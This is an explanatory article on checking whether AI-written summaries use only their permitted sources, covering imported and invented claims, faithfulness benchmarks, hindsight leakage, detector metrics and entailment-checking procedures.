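# How to check whether an AI summary used only its permitted sources

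## What does it mean for a summary to stay within its sources?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People use such models to summarize documents, such as a contract, a patient's notes or a few news articles. Often they want the model to rely only on the documents they supply, because they need to know what a particular contract says rather than what contracts usually say. The documents that a person supplies and tells the model to rely on are its *permitted sources*.

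A model can go beyond its permitted sources by making something up or by adding a fact it learned in training. The second is harder to catch, because anyone who looks the fact up will find it correct.

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled every sentence of 412 machine-written summaries. According to one of the news passages summarised, Jack Nicklaus hit a hole-in-one at Augusta at the age of 75. He had won his first green jacket there in 1963, when he was younger than any previous winner, and his sixth in 1986. Camilo Villegas made two holes-in-one on the same day, and the day's total of five equalled a record from 2002.

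Suppose a model must write a summary using only those facts. "Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986" stays within them. "Nicklaus was born in Columbus, Ohio" is true, but the passage doesn't support it, so it is an *imported claim*. "Nicklaus collected a seventh green jacket in 1990" is an *invented claim*, because neither the passage nor outside facts support it.

### Reading and remembering

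A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the process as

$$r_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $C$ is the supplied text, $Q$ is the request, and $r_1$ to $r_{i-1}$ are the tokens of the response so far. The model uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the response and repeats the process.

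The documents are to the right of the bar, where a user can edit or remove them. The model's *stored knowledge*, which it learned in training, is in $p$ itself, in the numerical weights that turn any input into probabilities. (Papers call this parametric knowledge because the weights are also called parameters.) Changing the prompt, even by deleting the golf passage, therefore doesn't remove what the model has stored about Nicklaus.

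Supplied text and stored knowledge compete inside the network. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarizes experiments by Sun and colleagues that identified two faults: attention heads, the components that carry information forward from the supplied text, can lose it, and feed-forward modules can overwrite it with stored knowledge. Supplied text can also displace stored knowledge. In over 60% of cases in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, putting even an irrelevant passage before a question made models drop an answer they had given correctly without it.

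A model can't do without stored knowledge entirely, because it needs some to understand what it reads, such as that an "ace" in golf is a hole-in-one. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by replacing the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous topics with fictitious ones and asking the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did worse on the fictitious text. They seldom failed by giving the real-world answer, so recall alone does not explain the drop. Familiarity with the content seems to help a model work with a text even when the answer has to come from the text.

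The same competition arises in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. These passages are the permitted sources, and the model writes from them, often with citations.

### What the instruction achieves

Telling a model to use only the supplied text does much to keep it from drawing on its own knowledge. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, put factual questions to six commercial models without supplying any facts. When the prompt let them draw on their own knowledge, they scored 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer. When it told them to answer "using only the provided facts", the score fell to 0.035. This test is easier than summarizing, because a model given no facts can comply by declining to answer. A summary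 contains plenty of material, and a remembered detail can slip in among the rest.

Ding and colleagues told their summarizers to use answers "provided solely by the text in the passage". Even so, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful to the passage, and about 9% of sentences across all the models needed outside knowledge to verify.

Researchers who want models to forecast past events have more rigorously tested a related instruction, which is to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that the instruction worked for about 82.5% of facts when the question asked for the fact directly, but for only about 19.2% when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them hasn't happened yet, but models often answered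 2021. Two models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions, though one of them still failed on about half.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore what they know when told to. Nine models forecast events from before their training ended, under an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. They also forecast events from after their training, which they could not have known. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance. The difficulty of questions about later events does not seem to explain the rest. On questions from late 2024, a model whose training covered that period forecast clearly better than one whose training did not, although the two were about equally good on events that neither had seen. The leak did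 not show in the models' written reasoning, over 98% of which contained no reference to anything after the cutoff.

Forecasting leaves a model little to work from except memory, so the leak in summarizing may well be smaller. In both tasks, though, an instruction changes only the input to $p$, not $p$ itself. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes a better prompt for this purpose but acknowledges that it "cannot guarantee true forgetting", so someone has to check the output.

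### True, supported, and from the sources

A *claim* is one checkable statement, and a sentence may contain several. A checker can ask whether a claim is true, whether the permitted sources support it, and whether it came from them. The sources *support* a claim if they entail it, meaning that the claim must be true if they are. Supported claims include those a reader can work out from the sources, such as the 23-year gap between 1963 and the sixth jacket. A claim's *origin* is whatever caused the model to make it, which may be the sources, the model's stored knowledge, or both.

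These properties come apart in almost every combination.

| Claim in the summary | True? | Supported by the passage? | Came from the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986 (the model read it) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986 (the model remembered it) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nicklaus was born in Columbus, Ohio | Yes | No | No |
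| Nicklaus collected a seventh green jacket in 1990 | No | No | No |
| Villegas tied the record with his two holes-in-one | No outside support found | No | Probably, by misreading |
| Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1985 (the passage misprints the year) | No | Yes | Yes |

The claim about Villegas is real model output. Ding and colleagues marked it as fabricated because the record in the passage was for the day's five holes-in-one, not for his two.

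The claim about 1986 causes the most trouble because the wording is the same whether the model read the date or remembered it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. In *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" both when the supplied document names the capital and when the document is about Canada. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) estimates that between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims came from memory, depending on the model. Most of the models attached citations to these claims about as often as to any others.

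Even when a claim is true and the passage supports it, where the model got the claim matters to someone who will use the same model on other documents, which may differ from what the model remembers. It also matters when support is hard to check. Wallat and colleagues point to legal and medical documents, which are complex enough that a reader has to trust the model to have used them properly. According to Abbas and colleagues, a passage that merely agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks confirmatory power. Origin arguably doesn't matter to a reader who only wants an accurate summary of one passage.

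### Older names for the same distinctions

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark every "hallucination", meaning any words that the article did not support. The paper distinguishes two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London named Sadiq Khan as the candidate's likely rival, but a system called Khan a "former London mayor". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that is not in the article, even if it is true. Another system correctly dated the same election to 2016, but the article did not give the year.

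Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in that study were false, so at the time an addition was very likely an error. Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so the figure should not be applied to systems today. A more lasting finding is that annotators also found hallucinations in 76.9% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written, because journalists add what they know. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions if they were factual, but a user who asks for a summary based only on the permitted sources has ruled out even factual additions.

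Another weakness of the split for this purpose is that it sorts errors by where the information seems to come from, although the annotators saw only the article and the summary. It also has no category for a claim that the source supports but the model produced from memory. Newer terms have gaps too. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines an "ungrounded" claim as one that may be true but lacks support in the retrieved passages, which puts Nicklaus's birthplace and his imaginary seventh jacket in the same class.

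*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a more fitting distinction between *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, and *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to produce it. The paper defines a training document's contribution by how the output would differ if the model had trained without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to passages in the prompt. The test there is to remove a passage and see whether the statement becomes less probable, which takes much less computation than retraining the model.

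Corroboration does not depend on which model wrote the text. The passage would support the sentence about the sixth jacket just as well if a different model or a person had written it, so anyone with the summary and the sources can check support. Contribution concerns a passage's effect on one model on one occasion. Studying it requires running that model again on altered input or looking inside it. Even then, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that knowledge in the weights can mask a passage's effect. A model that has stored the date may still write 1986 without the golf passage.

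### How to read a detector's score

Most of the methods for checking summaries are detectors, which flag some claims and pass the rest. Suppose a summary collection holds 100 claims, of which the sources fail to support 10, and a detector gives these results:

| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Passed | 2 | 81 |

*Recall* is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 8 of 17, or 47%. Accuracy is 89%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 90%. *Balanced accuracy* removes that advantage by averaging the accuracy on unsupported claims (80%) and supported claims (90%), which gives 85% for this detector and 50% for one that never flags anything.

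In practice, a detector can have high precision but low recall. When Ding and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to find unfaithful sentences, about 90% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful (90.1% precision), but it missed almost four in five of the unfaithful sentences (21.3% recall). Its balanced accuracy was 60.4%.

Precision also depends on how common unsupported claims are. If only 2% of claims were unsupported, a detector that catches 80% of unsupported claims and correctly passes 90% of supported ones would flag 16 unsupported claims and 98 supported ones in every thousand. Its precision would fall to 14%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%.

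Many detectors score each claim and let the user choose the cutoff. *AUROC* evaluates those scores without a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one unsupported and one supported claim, so a detector that orders 810 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.90. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. *CLADE* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

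A tool that is good at judging whether a source supports a claim may be useless for judging whether the claim came from that source, so a tool's score means little until one knows which kind of claim it was scored on detecting. Abbas and colleagues tested whether a standard tool for judging support could pick out claims that a model had made from memory. On one model, when the tool checked each claim against the passage it cited, its AUROC was 0.532, with a margin of error that included 0.5, the level expected from chance.

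### What a passing result certifies

A check *certifies* a conclusion when a passing result, together with stated assumptions, justifies it. Suppose the detector in the example passes the claim that Nicklaus collected his sixth jacket in 1986. Of the 83 claims it passed, 2 lacked support, so the pass certifies that the passage supports the claim, with about a 2.4% chance of error. This assumes that the detector saw the same passage as the model, and that the new summary's claims are as hard to judge as those in the test collection and as likely to lack support. Without the second assumption, the 2.4% figure no longer applies. Even if both assumptions hold, the pass does not certify that the passage has the year right or that the model got the year from it.

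Checking a summary's claims doesn't show what the summary leaves out. Maynez and colleagues noted that an entailment score is easy to game, because a document always entails its own first sentence. For the golf passage, the summary "Jack Nicklaus is 75" would pass the checks for truth and support, and the check for origin if the model had copied it, but it would omit the hole-in-one. They advised pairing such a score with a comparison to a human-written summary. When they used entailment to choose among the outputs of four systems, the share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system, but word overlap with the journalists' summaries fell.

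## How much outside knowledge may a faithful summary use?

One of the models that Ding and colleagues tested wrote that Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. The golf passage mentions his sixth green jacket but doesn't explain that the winner of the Masters receives one. A golf fan will find the model's sentence fully supported and may not notice having supplied that fact, but someone who has never watched golf won't find six Masters titles in the passage.

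*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that needs several such steps. A source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201), and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim, a reader has to add the running times, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the figures are for the theatrical editions, which the source states only for the first film.

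Two careful people can therefore agree on what a source says and what a claim means but still disagree about whether the source supports the claim. A result such as "90% of the claims are supported" has no fixed meaning until someone decides which of these steps to allow.

### The generic hearer

Rashkin and colleagues proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to $P$, $s$". The sentence must make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, so the hearer judges a fuller paraphrase, "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." A source that gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the release supports this paraphrase.

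In the paper's trials, five annotators first read each summary without the source to make sure they understood it, then checked it against the source and failed it if any detail was unsupported. Among the news summaries that annotators could understand, those from a system that only copies sentences passed 99.4% of the time, and those from a system that chooses its own wording passed 87.2% of the time. The highlights journalists had written for the same kind of article passed only 54.1% of the time. One described the football club Blackpool as bottom of their division, which the article didn't mention, possibly because the journalist assumed that sports readers knew.

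The paper acknowledges that the generic hearer is an idealization. Annotators differ in culture and expertise, and they disagreed even when instructed to apply the test strictly. Three of five annotators rejected a claim that Ann Veneman had won an award when the source called her only "she" and "Veneman". In a similar case, annotators accepted a claim about John Mayer based on a source that credited a charity to "Mayer", but two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, did not. The team eventually wrote conventions for when a surname is enough, but left users to decide how much inference to allow in general.

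Ding and colleagues object that guidelines based on AIS often don't specify how much common sense an annotator may apply. This is a serious problem for a benchmark, because its labels have to mean the same thing whoever assigns them. It matters less when checking summaries for a known audience, because the checker can replace the generic hearer with a real one, such as a cardiologist or a first-year law student.

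### Labels for the disputed cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the disputed cases their own labels in *FaithBench*. Eleven annotators marked passages in 660 summaries that ten models wrote from 66 source documents. An *unwanted* hallucination contradicts the source or adds something that is neither inferable from it nor factual. A *benign* hallucination is also clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it. A *questionable* passage is one that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.

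Annotators agreed fairly well about the clear cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.748 when distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. Agreement fell to 0.58 when benign cases counted as consistent and questionable ones formed a separate class. Both scores reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their disagreements; when they worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0.

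The choice of labels also changed which models looked best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with at least one in 49% of its summaries. When benign and questionable ones counted too, the share rose to 84% and the model fell to joint seventh. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second to first. (These percentages don't describe ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose documents on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

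The "benign" label is too broad for someone who wants only the sources, because it covers both claims that follow from the source by reasoning, which are supported, and claims that rest on world knowledge, which are not. Annotators also found the label hard to apply. One source described a Booker Prize shortlist and said that the prize was in its 46th year. A model dated the shortlist to 2014, and every annotator accepted this as consistent, although a reader would have to know which year was the 46th. Of the four annotators who judged the misreading about Villegas's record, one called it benign and two called it questionable.

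### Separating the document from the world

Ding and colleagues built a benchmark called VeriGray to make these distinctions more precise. Let $D$ be the document and $E$ be outside knowledge about the world. $E$ excludes knowledge of language, including vocabulary, grammar and what speakers normally imply, because nobody can read a document without it. The expression $D \vDash s$ means that $D$ entails the sentence $s$, and $D \cup E$ is the document and outside knowledge combined.

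| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, and every event, relation or state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | A summary joins the date on which a jet was shot down and the day its black box was opened, both of which are in the article |
| Implicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, but $s$ is not explicitly supported | "This is not the first time" a city got the championships without a bidding process; the article mentions that it also happened in 2007 |
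| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | A summary calls a fight Conor McGregor's eighth title defence, but it is his opponent's |
| Fabricated | $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $D \cup E \nvDash s$ | Villegas tied the record with his two holes-in-one |
| Out-dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $D \cup E \vDash s$ | Nicklaus won the Masters six times |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of $s$ or $D$ lead to different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007"; the article dates the protests to 2007, but not the move |

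A further label, *no-fact*, covers sentences such as "Would you like to learn more?"

The out-dependent label also covers claims that $E$ entails without any help from the passage, such as "Nicklaus was born in Columbus, Ohio." A user might be happy for a model to explain what a green jacket means but not to add a birthplace, and the label doesn't distinguish the two. It is also hard to separate knowledge of language from knowledge of the world. A model may use the fact that an "ace" is a hole-in-one, since that is vocabulary, but not the fact that a green jacket means a Masters title, although a golf glossary might well list both.

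The definitions work only if $D$ and $E$ never contradict each other, because in standard logic contradictory statements entail everything. If the passage misprinted the year of the sixth jacket as 1985, $D \cup E$ would entail any sentence, and even invented claims would count as out-dependent. These labels therefore suit accurate documents better than documents with mistakes.

### How often models rely on outside knowledge

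Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench, removing those that contradicted themselves and those less than twice as long as their summaries. They discarded FaithBench's labels but kept its summaries, including those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-8B. This gave them 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences.

Two graduate students who specialize in language processing judged every sentence, searching the web when the document did not support it directly. They had to cite a reliable page, such as a Wikipedia article, to label a sentence out-dependent. They could label a sentence unfaithful (contradicting or fabricated) only if they gave evidence from the document and explained their reasoning. Five language models then checked the labels for errors, and the students reviewed the flagged cases. This last step skipped the out-dependent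 and ambiguous sentences, so their labels were checked less than the rest.

In the 2025 results, 74% of sentences were labelled as supported, 61% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 15% were unfaithful, most of them fabricated. Another 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Unfaithful sentences made up 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output and 32% of Qwen3-8B's. Some sentences labelled fabricated may be true, because the label also covers true claims for which the annotators found no evidence.

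In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. A user who accepts outside knowledge would therefore object to about 6% of the sentences, while one who accepts none might object to as much as 22%. Automatic checkers don't solve this problem, since those given the VeriGray definitions mostly mistook out-dependent sentences for supported ones.

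### Does origin matter if the claim is supported?

AIS, FaithBench and VeriGray all compare a summary with a document, but none tests whether the model took a fact from that document or from its training. This omission is defensible because if a passage entails a sentence, a reader who trusts the passage can trust the sentence, however the model produced it. Worledge and colleagues list question answering and fact-checking among the uses that need only corroborative attribution.

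This argument assumes that someone has checked the support. Often nobody has, because people ask for summaries to avoid reading the documents. The summary is then their only evidence about what the document contains, and the strength of that evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{summary gives 1986} \mid \text{document gives 1986})}{P(\text{summary gives 1986} \mid \text{document gives another year})}$$

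Suppose a model working from the passage writes "1986" 95% of the time when the passage gives that year and 5% of the time when it gives another. Seeing "1986" in the summary then multiplies the odds that the passage gives that year by 19 (95/5). A model working from memory might write "1986" 95% of the time whatever the passage contains, in which case seeing "1986" leaves the odds unchanged. Similarly, a summary that agrees with the model's other answers may not be independent confirmation of them, because both may come from the same memory.

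Checking the passage removes this problem for that claim. Even then, where the claim came from can matter when the user needs the model to reason without certain knowledge, or when that knowledge affects which facts the model includes.

### Hindsight

An investor can check whether a trading strategy would have worked by giving a model old news and comparing its predictions with what happened next. The comparison is unreliable if the model learned the outcomes during training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this problem *temporal knowledge leakage*.

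One way to detect outside knowledge is to ask for something the supplied text can't reveal. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* tested models on predicting companies' risk factors from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies, and found evidence of hindsight in both. The earnings-call test is fairly close to summarizing, because the model works from a document. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model gets no document, only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A model that has never seen coverage of that date should choose "unknown".

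*DatedGPT* (2026) uses a series of models, with training data ending in successive years, to measure how much hindsight helps. A portfolio based on the models' predictions had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20 when each year's headlines were given to a model whose data ended the year before. The ratio rose to 3.65 when all the headlines were given to the latest model. Each model was trained from scratch on a similar amount of text, so better training data probably doesn't explain the improvement.

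Hindsight affects some subjects more than others. In Li and colleagues' forecasting experiments, telling models to ignore later events closed 91% of the gap between remembered and unknown events for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. They suggest that models find it harder to set aside heavily covered events. *TEMPO* (2026) reports that two models ranking stocks had leakage rates of 5.4% and 12.7% despite a reminder of the cutoff date, and cited later closing prices directly. Leakage was at most 4% when models predicted legal outcomes, for which the relevant precedents already existed.

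The supplied documents can also contain information from after the cutoff date. *TEMPO* found that news about later developments got past a strict date filter on the search results. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) estimates that using evidence from after a claim was made raised a fact-checking system's performance by 6.3 points. At most 3.1 of those points came from hindsight, because restricting the dates also left the system with less evidence.

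The wording of the restriction makes a difference. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, a different team from VeriGray's, found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. The paper treats a correct prediction as a failure if it relies on later information, which makes origin part of the definition. But its measure for single predictions is

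$$L = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = a^* \wedge t_e > t_c]$$

This equals 1, indicating a leak, whenever the prediction $\hat{y}$ matches the true outcome $a^*$ of an event at a time $t_e$ after the cutoff $t_c$. A correct forecast would therefore count as a leak even if the model used only evidence from before the cutoff. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model used later information.

### Choosing what to include

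Outside knowledge can also shape a summary without adding facts to it. A model summarizing a bank's 2006 annual report might lead with mortgage securities because its training data covered the 2008 financial crisis. Every sentence could pass a support check, but the summary would still mislead readers about what stood out in the report at the time.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) measured a related effect. Four models summarized descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London local authority, along with a copy of each description with the gender swapped. Llama 3's summaries showed no gender difference on any measure. Gemma mentioned physical health about 5% more often for men, and mental health about 8% more often. It used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection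 and Covid-19, while the summary of the same record for a woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

These differences arose mainly because Gemma left out or played down conditions that the women's records contained. Invented conditions were rare. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of almost 1.6 million opportunities, in which a summary named a condition missing from the record. Since the paired records differed only in gender, the difference presumably reflects associations that Gemma learned in training. Such an association is not a stored fact like Nicklaus's birthplace, and both Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024. But the summary that mentions "health complications" would pass a support check, and a care manager who relied on it could underestimate how much help the woman needed.

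For summaries of clinical notes, Worledge and colleagues consider it critical that the notes support what the summary says, but add that it could also be important to know whether irrelevant training material influenced the summary. That order of priority seems right. A reader who knows the document well and has checked every claim has little reason to care about such influence, but a reader who relies on the model to decide what is important has more.

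### A sample rule

A written rule can settle what counts as support, but not where a claim came from or why the model selected it. The rule needs careful wording because the wording affects automatic judges' verdicts. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared language models' verdicts on 900 answers with those of people who had judged whether the answers were factually correct. In most cases, the models agreed better with the people when told to judge factual correctness than when told to judge faithfulness to a reference answer. The two standards conflict over claims imported from outside the sources, so anyone who wants a summary to use only its sources must tell the judge to reject those claims.

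The instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) are stricter. They accept a sentence only if each factual claim in it is "directly supported by, or trivially entailed by" the source, and they resolve doubtful cases against the sentence. They do not specify which inferences are trivial, however. A fuller rule for a general audience might read:

A faithful summary may rely on the ordinary meanings of words and on everyday knowledge that any adult reader has, such as that nobody can be in two cities at once. It may also paraphrase the permitted sources, do arithmetic on their figures and dates, and combine passages that clearly concern the same person or thing. It may not rely on any other outside fact about a particular person, place, organization or event, even if the fact is true and famous. Specialist knowledge is also excluded unless the permitted sources include a glossary that supplies it.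 For example, if a source says that Nicklaus won six green jackets, the summary may say that he won the Masters six times only if the glossary explains the green jacket. The summary's wording may be weaker or less certain than the source's, but not stronger, so an anonymous allegation must still be presented as an allegation. A checker should replace pronouns and other references with what they stand for, then judge each claim against the permitted sources alone. If a claim has more than one reasonable reading, the sources must support every one of them, and the checker should reject any claim that remains in doubt.

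## How does an entailment checker decide whether a source supports a claim?

Applying a rule like this by hand means comparing every claim in a summary with every part of the sources. Anyone with many summaries to check will want an *entailment checker*, a model that takes a source and a claim and predicts whether the source supports the claim. Many checkers return a score between 0 and 1, which users treat as the probability of support. The verdict on a summary also depends on how the checking procedure divides the text and combines these scores.

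### From a summary to a score

Suppose a model summarizes the golf passage like this: "Jack Nicklaus, who was born in Columbus, Ohio, collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. At 75 he made a hole-in-one at Augusta, and Camilo Villegas made two on the same day."

The first step is to split the summary into claims, usually with a language model. This summary contains four, two in each sentence. Each claim must also make sense on its own, so the splitter changes "he" to "Nicklaus", and "made two on the same day" to "made two holes-in-one on the day Nicklaus made his". *DecMetrics* (2025) calls this decontextualization. It also screens for content that nobody could verify, such as hypothetical examples, because counting it might penalize a summary unfairly.

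Next, the procedure finds the parts of the source that bear on each claim. A short source can go to the checker whole. If a source is too long for the checker to read at once, the procedure splits it into passages and either searches for the relevant ones or tries them all. In this example, the golf text is split into passage A, about Nicklaus's career and his hole-in-one, and passage B, about Villegas and the record. The checker then scores every claim against both passages. The scores below are made up.

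| Claim | Passage A | Passage B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicklaus was born in Columbus, Ohio | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Nicklaus made a hole-in-one at Augusta at the age of 75 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Villegas made two holes-in-one on the day Nicklaus made his | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The usual rule for combining scores takes the maximum over passages and then the average over claims. If $M(d_i, s_j)$ is the checker's score for claim $s_j$ against passage $d_i$, and the summary has $m$ claims, the summary's score is

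$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M(d_i, s_j)$$

In the example this is (0.04 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.735.

The rule uses the maximum because one supporting passage is enough. Averaging would give the claim about the sixth jacket a score of 0.505, although passage A states it outright. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining passage scores on eight collections of long-document summaries with human labels. The checker MiniCheck reached a mean balanced accuracy of 63.3% with the maximum, 58.1% with the average and 56.5% with the minimum.

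Averaging over claims is harder to defend when the summary must use only its permitted sources. The score of 0.735 would clear a cutoff of 0.5, even though one claim in four comes from outside those sources. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) uses a stricter rule, under which a response passes only if every claim in it passes. The summary would then correctly fail because of the claim about the birthplace.

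The strict rule magnifies the effect of the checker's mistakes. If its errors were independent, a checker that correctly passes 95% of supported claims would reject about 40% of flawless ten-claim summaries. The unsupported claims it misses also add up. On one set of dialogue summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo underestimated a system's error rate by up to 12.9 percentage points when they counted claims, and by up to 29.8 when they counted whole responses.

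Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar's *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a compromise in which a response is flagged if the source confidently contradicts even one claim. That works for a wrong date. But nothing in the golf passage contradicts a birthplace in Columbus, so this rule could miss exactly those claims that are true but came from outside the source. For checking source use, a separate verdict on each claim is more useful than any single score.

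### Errors from splitting

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can remove an error before the checker runs. For example, "Villegas tied the record with his two holes-in-one" is wrong because the record was for all five holes-in-one made that day. A splitter might turn it into "Villegas made two holes-in-one" and "Players tied a record that day". The passage supports both claims, because neither includes the false link between his two holes-in-one and the record. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites research showing that aggressive splitting strips context in this way, and describes a conflict between isolating a fact and keeping the context that gives it meaning.

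Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which its splitter left a complex statement whole and the checker passed it on partial evidence. A checker could easily make this error on the sentence about Columbus and the sixth jacket, since most of it matches the passage.

Pronouns are another source of error. Suppose a summary reads, "Nicklaus made a hole-in-one on the same day as Villegas. He also made one on the eighth hole." Most readers would take "he" to be Nicklaus, which makes the second sentence false. If the splitter rewrites that sentence as "Villegas made a hole-in-one on the eighth hole," it corrects the summary's error before the claim is checked.

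Such errors seem uncommon with current splitters. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 split claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that a reader could not understand alone. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 segments. Five had slightly changed in meaning, three needed further splitting, two had unresolved references and one was uninformative. Correcting the splits changed the average score over all 120 segments by only 0.006. But an average can hide a serious error in one claim, and neither check shows how often splitting conceals an error like the one about Villegas.

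Whether to split a summary into separate claims before checking it depends on the checker. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran several checkers on whole summaries and on separate claims. Across four datasets, splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of a small version of MiniCheck from 62.5% to 68.8%. For a version about 20 times larger, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 71.2%. A larger model may be able to separate the facts itself, in which case splitting mainly removes context.

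Results for a newer system, *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), show both effects. The system splits each claim into parts and asks several models questions about them. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of full-length news articles, while one of those models caught 21 when it read each summary whole. For eight of the 15 summaries that only GauntletScore judged correctly, it succeeded because reading one sentence at a time isolated a wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, it did worse than the single model. It accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while the single model accepted 88%, often because it rejected a claim over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

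*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that such results are mixed because splitting a claim helps only when each part comes with its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Ding and colleagues took a reasonable middle course in VeriGray. They gave the judge one sentence at a time, along with the whole summary, and had the judge itself break the sentence into facts.

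### Kinds of checker

Some older metrics turned a detail of the summary into a question, such as "In what year did Nicklaus collect his sixth green jacket?", answered it from the source and compared that answer with the summary's. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) reviews these metrics alongside entailment models and prompted language models. The question-based method depends on a good question and a good answer, whereas an entailment checker judges the claim directly.

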